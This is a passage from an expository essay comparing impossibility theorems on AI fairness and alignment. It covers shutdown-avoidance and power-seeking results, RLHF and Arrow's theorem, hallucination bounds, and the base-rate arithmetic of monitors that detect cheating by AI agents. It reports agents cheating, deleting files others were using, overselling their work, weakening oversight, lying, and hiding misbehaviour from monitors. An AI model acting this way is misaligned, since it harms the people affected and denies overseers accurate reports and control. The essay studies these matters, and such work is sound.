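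Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that an agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. Its training therefore doesn't limit the rewards it assigns to the states ahead, so rearranging those rewards always produces another goal that fits the training. If the agent cares enough about the future and there are *n* states that it could keep revisiting, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%.

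The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly. This favours continuing to run more than the robot example did, where a robot that shut down earned the shutdown reward forever. The proof also requires that no reward be negative, since an agent facing endless penalties might do better to shut down.

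Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions as simplifying assumptions. The random choice of goal is the hardest to accept, and their own example counts against it. The CoinRun agent learned a simple goal that carried over predictably to new levels. Most reward functions that fit its training would have assigned unrelated values to the new positions, just as most functions that fit the 992 addition problems give wrong answers elsewhere. CoinRun is good evidence that a system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing, but it does not show that the wrong goal will resemble a random one.

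### How people have used the theorems

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark cites the theorems as established results and describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" in the settings where proof and measurement are now possible: optimal policies with symmetrical reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions like Krakovna and Kramar's, and small simulated worlds in which researchers have measured the incentives. He notes that "most reward functions" does not mean all. His summary is accurate, but readers could easily quote "proven or measured" without the list of settings.

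Clark's own argument is that an agent with any goal that takes time to achieve will achieve less of it by shutting down too early. Because this argument doesn't count goals, it avoids Gallow's question about how to distribute desires, but Clark concedes that it shows only the incentive's direction, not its size. Other considerations may outweigh the incentive, so the argument does not predict what an agent will do. The incentive can also reverse if the agent is unsure of its goal and expects people to stop it only when it is making a mistake. Nor does the argument cover agents with gaps in their preferences, where they neither prefer one of two outcomes nor consider them equally good. One proposal for keeping AI systems easy to shut down would create such gaps on purpose.

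In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei takes the risk of power-seeking seriously but criticizes people who think it makes disaster inevitable. He thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He particularly objects to the assumption that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, and writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex.

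The theorems state their conditions exactly, and a single reward function can represent many concerns at once. But Amodei's criticism does apply to anyone who presents the theorems as proof about systems that nobody has shown to meet those conditions. Some of his critics answered that the incentives are facts about the world, and that any system capable of very ambitious work will tend to act on them. Others defended him with the example of a programming agent that might understand that taking over the world would help it finish a piece of software, and still just write the code, because its training shaped it to do that.

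In 2024, lobbyists, activists and researchers were asking Washington for sweeping new laws, and Turner complained that some of their proposals rested on unsound arguments about scheming. Thorstad similarly argues that the case for existential risk should be as strong as the political response to it. He mentions the international summit that Britain held in 2023 and SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Both reflected broad concern about AI, and he does not trace either to the theorems.

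Neither critic's argument rules out regulation. Turner still supported testing models for scheming, and thought it reasonable to require specific countermeasures if anyone observed an AI system seeking power on its own. Such a rule would depend on what a system did, so legislators could adopt it without deciding what most reward functions favour.

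## 2019–2026: impossibility theorems about aligned AI and how they were read

Some theorems about AI show that several reasonable-sounding conditions cannot all be met at once, which makes them more like the fairness theorems than the power-seeking theorems are. Readers have often remembered the conclusion without the conditions, as they did with the fairness theorems.

### Four principles that lead in a circle

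In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) applied theorems from population ethics to AI. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He had in mind systems that ration medical care, control weapons or score defendants, and he cited both 2016 fairness proofs as further cases of competing objectives.

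The simplest theorem he uses, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions. In an invented example, a number measures each person's welfare, and a score from 1 to 3 means a life barely worth living.

| Population | Required comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a thousand people at 100 | At least as good as population 4 | Some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living |
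| 2: the same thousand at 101, plus a million others at 1 | At least as good as population 1 | Making everyone happier and adding lives worth living does not make things worse |
| 3: all 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good as population 2 | If enough people are badly off, equality at a slightly higher level is at least as good |
| 4: all 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better than population 3 | Everyone is better off, and equally so |

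The last three rows imply that population 4 is better than population 1, which contradicts the first row. An objective function gives every outcome a number, so it cannot satisfy all four conditions. Eckersley argues that learning the function from human feedback does not help if the result still ranks every outcome, because the people giving the feedback hold the same conflicting principles.

Eckersley's solution is to let the system be uncertain. In one version, it can treat two outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that it must then leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would settle it. In a second version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison. Any ranking of the four populations breaks at least one condition, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 100%, and at least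 one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* comparisons, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

The system still has to act. Suppose it is 75% confident in each of the four comparisons. If it always moved to whichever of two populations was probably better, it would go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Eckersley suggests a better rule, under which the system acts only if one option is more likely than the others to be the best by some margin, and otherwise asks a person. In this example each population could have a 25% chance of being the best, so the system would ask. He admits that any such rule will sometimes violate the conditions, even if only by doing nothing.

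Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list Eckersley's paper among the proven impossibility theorems but leave out what it says about uncertain objectives. They also name Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, as the most famous limit of this kind. Eckersley had set Arrow's theorem aside because its constraints "may not apply to AI systems."

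### Three labellers and no winner

Arrow's theorem matters for AI because developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. When labellers disagree, the reward model in effect combines their preferences into a single ranking, as a voting rule does.

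Suppose three labellers rank three answers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | A | B | C |
| Labeller 2 | B | C | A |
| Labeller 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each labeller's preferences are consistent, but the majority preference is circular, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in the middle of the twentieth century. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, whatever rankings people submit. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

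- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The order of two options in the group ranking depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it does not always produce a ranking, as the three labellers show.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that any consistent rule meeting the first two conditions "must grant all decision-making authority to a single individual." This is a fair statement of the theorem, but ordinary RLHF does not meet the second condition, so the theorem does not imply that RLHF puts one labeller in charge.

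According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by the Borda count, provided nothing restricts the scores it can give. Under the Borda count, an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank R first, G second and B third, and three people rank B first, R second and G third. R gets 7 points, B gets 6 and G gets 2. In a simulation of this example, RLHF produced a model that chose R almost every time, even though three of the five people prefer B to R.

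If G were not an option, B would beat R by three votes to two. Adding G, an answer that nobody ranks first, therefore changes the winner from B to R. Arrow's second condition forbids this. Some people would accept the change, since R is nobody's last choice and two people rank B last.

The theorem covers only rankings, so it also would not apply if labellers reported how much better one answer was than another, on a scale that meant the same thing for everyone. Ordinary RLHF does not collect this information. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) analyses how RLHF differs from an election and what this means for reading such theorems. One difference is that a reward model has to score answers that no labeller has seen.

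Developers can also give up the single ranking. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a model so that people prefer its answers to a competing model's as often as possible. With the three labellers above, the model would give each answer a third of the time.

People have over-read Arrow's theorem outside AI as well. Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, describes the common view that the theorem rules out any fair voting system. He accepts the proof but objects that Arrow's "dictator" coerces nobody and could match the result by chance. He is right about coercion, but his point about chance is also a misreading, because a voter who happened to agree with the result of one election would not meet Arrow's definition. The theorem shows that every ranking rule breaks one of Arrow's conditions for some set of votes, but not how often such votes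 occur.

### How often people's preferences form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) took up that question for RLHF in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Leaving ties aside, they proved that a reward model can agree with every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They estimated that, with three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide labellers among the six rankings produce a cycle. With at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

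"At least one" is easy to satisfy. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three. If 6% of those sets were cyclic, there would be about seven cycles, and the other 113 sets would pose no problem.

The result also assumes that labellers draw their rankings at random. Liu and colleagues allow some answers to be more popular than others, but only up to a fixed ratio, however many answers there are. Real labellers may agree much more than this when one answer is excellent and another is gibberish. The theorem is therefore most relevant to questions that divide people.

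Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, had a larger cyclic component than sampling noise alone would explain. This does not mean that majorities often form cycles, because Xing's test also counts cases where the majorities are consistent but their sizes do not fit any single set of scores.

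Ordinary training can fail to find a reward model that respects every majority, even when one exists. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best answer and C the worst, but labellers find it hard to notice what makes A better. With the numbers Xing suggests, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, so there is no cycle. Yet a standard reward model ranks B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%.

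Other evidence on cycles is less direct:

- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large exam for language models. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy and speed, not people.
- *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a broad collection of rankings, including sports results. In 86% of cases, one option beat every other, and in another 8% an option was unbeaten but tied with a rival. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle. City rankings were much less orderly, with a clear winner in only 37%.
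- *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that the system almost always elected the candidate who would have beaten each of the others one to one, so such a candidate nearly always existed.

This evidence suggests that cycles are uncommon when people choose among a few options, and that their frequency depends heavily on the subject. None of it measures cycles among a chatbot's possible answers to one question, the kind Liu and colleagues' theorem is about.

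Developers may also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data pipeline that looks for cycles and corrects or down-weights the comparisons that cause them. This makes sense if a labeller was careless, but the paper also lists disagreement between groups of labellers as a cause, and correcting those cycles may hide a real conflict.

### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader claim, that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once. Their formal definitions differ from the properties they use to argue for the conflict:

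| Property | Definition | Argument for the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | The estimate of how much people value the system's behaviour on average is within *ε* of the truth | The amount of data needed grows with the size of the population |
| Tractable | The data and computing required grow no faster than a polynomial | The same |
| Robust | Average value stays above a minimum with probability at least 1 − *δ* when conditions change | The system must withstand the worst possible change |

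In the abstract, Sahoo and colleagues say they prove an exponential lower bound on the computation needed to combine representativeness with robustness. The paper contains no such proof. It has an "Informal Trilemma Statement", followed by arguments that each pair of properties excludes the third, and a limitations section that refers to "complexity sketches".

The definitions make a proof harder to find than the sketches suggest. A random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate an average on a 0-to-1 scale to within 0.01, 95% of the time, whether the population is one million or eight billion. Training requires estimates for many possible versions of a system, so the total requirement could be far higher, but a proof would have to show that. The definition of robustness also lets a system fail under a small share of changes, so it does not require finding the single worst change,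 which may be computationally hard, as Sahoo and colleagues say.

The first definition also falls short of what most people mean by representing diverse values. It concerns an average, so a system could meet it while treating a minority terribly, as long as the reward model estimated the average correctly.

There are still good reasons to expect some tension. Sahoo and colleagues note that developers often recruit similar labellers because their judgements agree more, which makes training easier but leaves out other views. Recruiting more widely costs more and could give people trying to corrupt the data more ways in. This supports the trilemma as a description of current practice but does not establish a limit on every possible method.

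Sahoo and colleagues worry that developers will use the trilemma to excuse biased systems, much as Green and Hu worried about the phrase "impossibility of fairness". They write that current systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits." They also suggest relaxing the conditions, for example by protecting a core set of human rights instead of every cultural preference, or by defending only against plausible attacks.

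### Facts that appear only once

A better-established result concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Such facts can't be inferred from a general rule, so a model can learn them only by seeing them stated.

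Their theorem applies to a calibrated model, but "calibrated" has a different meaning here than it does for risk scores. Among statements to which the model gives a certain probability, the average frequency in ordinary text must match that probability. Such a model hallucinates for the following reasons:

1. Future text will contain true statements that were not in the training data. The share of training statements that appeared exactly once is a good estimate of how common these will be. In the same way, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species.
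2. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen.
3. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples that give the only answer to a question, *w* the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* a measure of how far the model is from being calibrated. With at least 99% probability,

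error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Take birthdays, for which there are 364 wrong dates, and suppose that 20% of the training statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives these minimum error rates:

| Training statements | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

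The floor approaches about 19.5% as the data grow, as long as the share of one-off statements stays the same. It stays below 20% because the term 2/*w* does not shrink with more data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can come close to this floor. With 100 million statements, this method would produce a calibrated model that is wrong at most 20.1% of the time.

The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If 20 million people had their birthdays mentioned once and 8 million had theirs mentioned ten times each, the people mentioned once would account for 20% of the statements but 71% of the people.

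The original theorem gives no minimum for birthdays, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which is 82 percentage points when there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. It works better for lunches, where there are vastly more false statements for each true one. The theorem also assumes that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, and makes a related assumption about their frequency. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about frequency, the bound is uninformative once the training data are large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

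The theorem sets no minimum for facts that appear many times. If every birthday appeared ten times, *s* would be zero. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for models to invent references to published articles, since most articles appear in several places. Models did invent them, so there must have been another cause, perhaps limited capacity.

### "Inevitable" and "I don't know"

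Many people have concluded that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues cite the journalists Jones (2025) and Leffer (2024) as examples, along with a technical paper by Xu and colleagues. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* may have encouraged this reading, although it includes the essential condition that the models are calibrated. In the paper, Kalai and Vempala write that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable."

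The 2025 paper gives a counterexample. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

That kind of miscalibration is not necessarily a fault. A model that admits ignorance whenever it is unsure may report its own confidence very accurately but imitate ordinary text poorly. Anyone who takes "calibrated" to mean "honest about uncertainty" will therefore wrongly conclude from the theorem that honest models must make things up.

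A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but one that always says "I don't know" is useless. Kalai and colleagues cite work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, two of the three researchers who proved the 2016 theorem on risk scores. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

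The bound applies most directly to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Developers can then train them to guess less, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this. Nine of the ten tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would usually score higher than one that abstained. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

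This result is mainly about reliability and partly about alignment. A model that gets an obscure birthday wrong lacks information, and giving it better goals would not supply that information. The alignment problem is that developers want a model to admit ignorance but reward it for guessing. The theorem does not make this problem unavoidable, because developers can change the scoring.

### Proofs that cover less than their names suggest

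The hallucination bound at least has a condition in its title. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that some impossibility theorems about AI "are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit application." They apply this criticism to some of Yampolskiy's own work.

His argument that AI is uncontrollable is an example. The proof concerns "explicit control", in which a system takes every command literally, and relies on paradoxical commands that refer to themselves, such as an order to disobey that very order. The survey acknowledges that the same argument would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. It leaves open whether people could control a system that used common sense or worked out what they meant.

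The "unexplainability" theorem treats an explanation as a formal proof and requires it to be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Someone refused a bank loan usually needs much less. Another theorem rules out predicting exactly and consistently what a smarter system will do. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that it still allows imperfect but useful predictions, and they ask how accurate these would need to be. The answer depends on the task, since an error that hardly matters in a film recommendation could be fatal in a power station.

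## Which lessons about base rates, idealized settings and policy use carry over

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call an AI system misaligned whenever the reward function behind its choices differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, and they count fairness and bias as "fundamentally alignment problems". Eckersley expected almost any set of competing objectives to produce impossibility theorems like those about fairness. He suspected that theorems about wellbeing are more common only because economists have modelled it for over a century.

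*Embracing Contradiction*, by Gordon Dai and Yunze Xiao, is the closest published precedent for applying a lesson from fairness to alignment. It argues that developers should keep conflicting fairness measures and set an acceptable range for each, because each measure reflects some group's idea of fairness. It extends this advice to aligning AI with people who hold different values. None of these works compares how people received the fairness theorems and the alignment theorems, so any lesson from that comparison is only an inference from the two histories.

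### A hypothetical detector of cheating

One lesson about base rates carries over exactly. Chouldechova's identity is arithmetic on the counts of true and false positives and negatives, so it holds for a detector that flags cheating by AI agents as well as for a court that flags defendants.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти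 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

Now imagine a detector that misses 10% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, whichever model it monitors. The detector is hypothetical, but the base rates are Gray Swan's. Over 10,000 runs of each model, it would give these results:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Grok 4.7 |
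|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of cheating | 0.8% | 8.0% | 50.9% |
| Cheating runs flagged | 72 | 720 | 4,581 |
| Honest runs flagged | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| PPV | 42% | 89% | 99% |

The detector has the same error rates in all three columns, yet a flag is probably wrong for Astra and almost certainly right for Grok 4.7. For a flag to be as reliable for Astra as for Grok 4.7, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one in 13,000 of Astra's honest runs instead of one in 100, assuming it still missed 10% of the cheating.

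The arithmetic of the fairness theorems carries over to AI models without the ethical conflict. Few people think that a company owes two AI models equal error rates, so it can use a stricter cutoff for one of them. An American court that used a stricter cutoff for one race would face a constitutional challenge. For the company, false positives mainly lead to wasted or harmful work.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how false positives can matter when developers use a lie detector in training. In a method called SOLiD, more careful and more expensive labellers review the responses that the detector flags, so every false positive takes up some of their time. A variant called SOLiD-Defer gives flagged responses a negative reward without this review, so a false positive penalizes the model for telling the truth. If the model lied as rarely as Astra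 cheats, and the detector had the error rates in the table, 58% of the penalized responses would be truthful.

The same study reports the "undetected deception rate", the share of all responses that are deceptive and that the detector misses. This equals the base rate of deception multiplied by the detector's false negative rate, so very different models can have the same rate. For example, the rate is 1% if a model lies in 10% of its responses and the detector catches 90% of the lies, or if a model lies in 2% and the detector catches half. The study acknowledges that a low rate can mean either a more honest model or lies that are easier to detect.

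A real detector may also have different error rates for different models. *Did you lie?* (2026) counted false confessions, in which a model admits to a trait that nobody trained it to have. On four traits, including a tendency to invent citations, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If the hypothetical detector had a 20% false positive rate for a model that cheated as rarely as Astra, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

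### Measuring how often agents misbehave

Court records count arrests, not offences, and published rates of AI misbehaviour have a similar weakness because they often count a monitor's verdicts. If the hypothetical detector were the only source of data, Astra's cheating rate would appear to be 1.7% instead of 0.8%, and a model that never cheated would appear to cheat in 1% of runs.

Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

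true rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

For Astra, this is (1.71% − 1%) / 0.89, or 0.8%. Nobody can correct arrest data in a similar way with much confidence, because nobody has a large sample of defendants whose offences are all known. AI researchers are better placed, since they can keep a full record of what an agent did and have people check some of it by hand. People can still disagree about whether a particular action was cheating.

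The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) partly follows this approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used cheating cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor misses. Because the monitor misses some, AISI treats its results as lower bounds. This is safe only if the missed cheating runs outnumber the honest runs wrongly flagged. If 2% of runs involve cheating and the monitor misses a tenth of them, a false positive rate above about 0.2% makes the reported figure too high.

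A fall in flag counts can also mislead. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This does not necessarily mean that it misbehaved half as often. If a model misbehaved in 2% of tasks, the hypothetical detector would flag 2.8% of them. A newer model with half as many flags would have a true rate of about 0.4%, a fall of more than three-quarters. But if the newer model were better at hiding its misbehaviour, the real improvement could be smaller than the flags suggest, or zero.

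A base rate from one setting may not hold in another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real coding sessions that the research organisation Transluce examined with an AI judge, tuned particularly to avoid false positives in severe cases. The judge found severe overselling, where an agent misrepresents how much it has achieved, in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of Transluce's own. The rates for weakening the monitoring or review of the agent's work without permission were 1.9% and zero. With the hypothetical detector's error rates, a flag for severe overselling would be right 62% of the time in the public sessions but only 8% of the time in Transluce's. Zhang also warns against using the data to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

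ProPublica's reporters once mixed up two denominators, and comparisons of AI cheating rates carry the same risk. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. It contrasts this with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Only the 3.4% figure has the same denominator as the 37.1%. The 22 models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so successful cheating occurred in about 15% of all attempts. The gap between the audits remains large, but the choice of denominator explains part of the contrast between 37.1% and 0.3%.

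Kouremetis also tried to stop the cheating with instructions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some prompts made four models cheat more. Penn and Patty had to model how people might respond to a rule, but a developer can run the same agent under two rules and compare the results. Less cheating would also make the hypothetical detector's flags less reliable. If 33.0% and 8.5% were the base rates, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 98% to 89%.

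### Why a count of goals is not a base rate

The power-seeking theorems also involve a proportion, but "most reward functions" is not the base rate of dangerous goals. The comparison is a useful reminder to ask what the proportion is a share of. The base rate in Broward County was a share of defendants, while the proportion in the theorems is a share of the ways to rearrange rewards. That share depends on how somebody divides up the states, as the Dreamland example showed.

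The robot example shows how far the two kinds of proportion can differ. Four of the six arrangements of rewards favoured entering the room over shutting down. If training produces each of those four only 2.5% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time, the robot will enter the room in just 10% of cases. With different training, it could enter every time.

Gray Swan's results illustrate how much can depend on the model. The environments were the same for all 20 models, so a count of the possible goals in those environments would be the same for each, yet cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. Cheating on a task is not the same as avoiding shutdown, and these tests were not designed to check the theorems. Still, this kind of evidence could turn a claim about possible goals into a claim about actual systems.

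Even good measurements may not give the base rate for AI systems that nobody has built yet. A county's defendants next year will probably resemble this year's in many ways, but a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and developers may train it differently. This difference is a reason to look for theoretical arguments as well as test results, and it is the best case for continuing to study power-seeking formally.

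### What happens when an assumption is relaxed

Critics have objected to idealized assumptions in both kinds of theorem, but those assumptions concern different things. In the 2016 fairness theorems, the unrealistic standard is exact equality between groups, and the proofs don't require an idealized judge or algorithm. Allowing small differences between groups therefore weakens the conflict gradually, although a less accurate tool may still be unable to meet the looser standard.

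The first power-seeking theorems unrealistically assume that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli later reached a similar conclusion without this assumption, so a conclusion does not always depend on the idealized assumptions first used to prove it. The assumption that every arrangement of rewards counts equally matters more, since unequal weights can reverse what the agent is likely to do.

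Some alignment theorems idealize the standard, as the fairness theorems do. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, consider an AI agent that reports how confident it is before it acts. A supervisor approves the action if the reported confidence is high enough. They prove that if some tasks are beyond the agent's reliable competence, it cannot be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous all at once. It can achieve any two:

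- It can choose the best action and report its confidence honestly, but ask for help when unsure.
- It can choose the best action and always act alone, but exaggerate its confidence to win approval.
- It can report honestly and always act alone, but keep to safe actions that may be less useful.

The conflict comes from the agent's rewards. Let *p* be the true chance that an action will succeed and *r* the confidence that the agent reports. In a simple version, the agent loses (*r* − *p*)² for misreporting and gains *b* if the supervisor approves. Without *b*, the agent does best by reporting *p*. With an approval threshold of 80%, an agent whose true chance is below 80% gains by exaggerating whenever (0.8 − *p*)² is less than *b*. If *b* is 0.04, the agent will report 80% for every task with a true chance between 60% and 80%. Lowering *b* to 0.01 narrows that range to between 70% and 80%.

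Reducing the reward for approval makes the problem smaller, much as allowing a tolerance eases the conflict between fairness measures. Lovén and colleagues describe their result as "a structural trade-off, not a catastrophic failure", and claim only that it is impossible to reach all three maximums exactly.

The effect of relaxing an assumption varies from theorem to theorem:

| Theorem | Idealized assumption | If someone relaxes it |
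|---|---|---|
| 2016 fairness theorems | Groups match exactly | The conflict weakens gradually |
| Power-seeking theorem for optimal policies | The agent always finds the best policy | A similar conclusion holds for agents that new settings can redirect |
| Both power-seeking theorems | Every allowed arrangement counts equally | The tendency can weaken or reverse |
| Behavioral Credibility Trilemma | All three properties are at their maximum | The conflict shrinks as the reward for approval falls |
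| Hallucination bound | The model matches the frequencies of ordinary text | The model can avoid errors by abstaining, but answers fewer questions |
| Arrow's theorem | The rule must handle every possible set of rankings | Majority voting works whenever there is no cycle |

A critic who calls a theorem "idealized" therefore also has to show that its conclusion depends on the unrealistic assumption.

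### When approximate success is not enough

The fairness debate produced overstatements in both directions. Some people heard that fairness was impossible, and others later concluded that the impossibility hardly mattered in practice. Dai and Xiao write that theoretical impossibilities "dissolve into manageable tradeoffs" when people accept approximate success. Much of their evidence on fairness comes from Bell and colleagues, whose program was given the true outcomes in advance.

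*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* defines a total "unfairness budget" across several measures for models whose scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. Changing such a model without changing its accuracy leaves the total the same, so improving one measure makes another worse. Anyone who reports that a tool is now nearly fair on two measures should also report how the other measures changed.

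Letting a tool pass difficult cases to a person can also make a theorem seem easier to avoid than it is. Raghavan describes work by Madras and colleagues and by Canetti and colleagues in which such a tool can, in theory, satisfy any combination of fairness criteria on the cases it keeps. For example, if one group of 100 people has 50 positives and another group of 100 has 40, the tool can hand a judge 20 people from the first group, 18 of them positive. That leaves 32 positives among 80 people, so the base rate is 40% in both groups among the cases the tool keeps, and the 2016 theorems no longer prevent it from meeting all the criteria on those cases.

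But the judge now has to decide 20 cases from the first group and none from the second. The theorems still apply to the tool and the judge together. A language model that replies "I don't know" similarly avoids a falsehood by leaving the user to find the answer elsewhere. Both policies can be sensible, especially if the judge or user has better information, but someone still has to deal with the hard cases.

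Tolerances are harder to carry over to alignment when a single failure could do great harm. Großmann (2026) accepts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures add up. An agent that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times in 100 million. He adds that one failure can spread if an AI system copies itself, and that competition may favour systems whose behaviour drifts from what people intended.

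The harm from a lender's mistakes grows roughly in line with their number, so a regulator can estimate the harm from a five-point gap between groups and perhaps accept it. There may be no acceptable rate for a failure that could spread beyond anyone's control. Dai and Xiao allow for this by saying that tolerances should depend on the risks in each setting. The disagreement is therefore about how rare and how harmful the failures will be, and proofs about exact alignment don't establish either.

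Großmann's own impossibility results are limited in a different way, because many concern the worst case. For instance, he cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no procedure can decide, for every system of a very general type, whether it has a given alignment property. He acknowledges that people may still be able to verify restricted systems or narrow properties. His results count against any promise of a general certificate of alignment, but they do not show how often a particular system will fail.

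### One theorem, several policies

Both kinds of theorem have reached policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, cites the fairness theorem, two replies to it, and a survey of AI impossibility results by Brcic and Yampolskiy. Brcic and Yampolskiy offer those results to policy researchers as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings".

Theorems in both fields can be used equally well to warn against impossible legal requirements. One example is a rule that risk tools must pass every fairness test. In AI, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that some of the theorems they survey rule out a 100% guarantee of security. A law requiring such a guarantee would ban every system to which those theorems apply, whether or not the legislature intended that.

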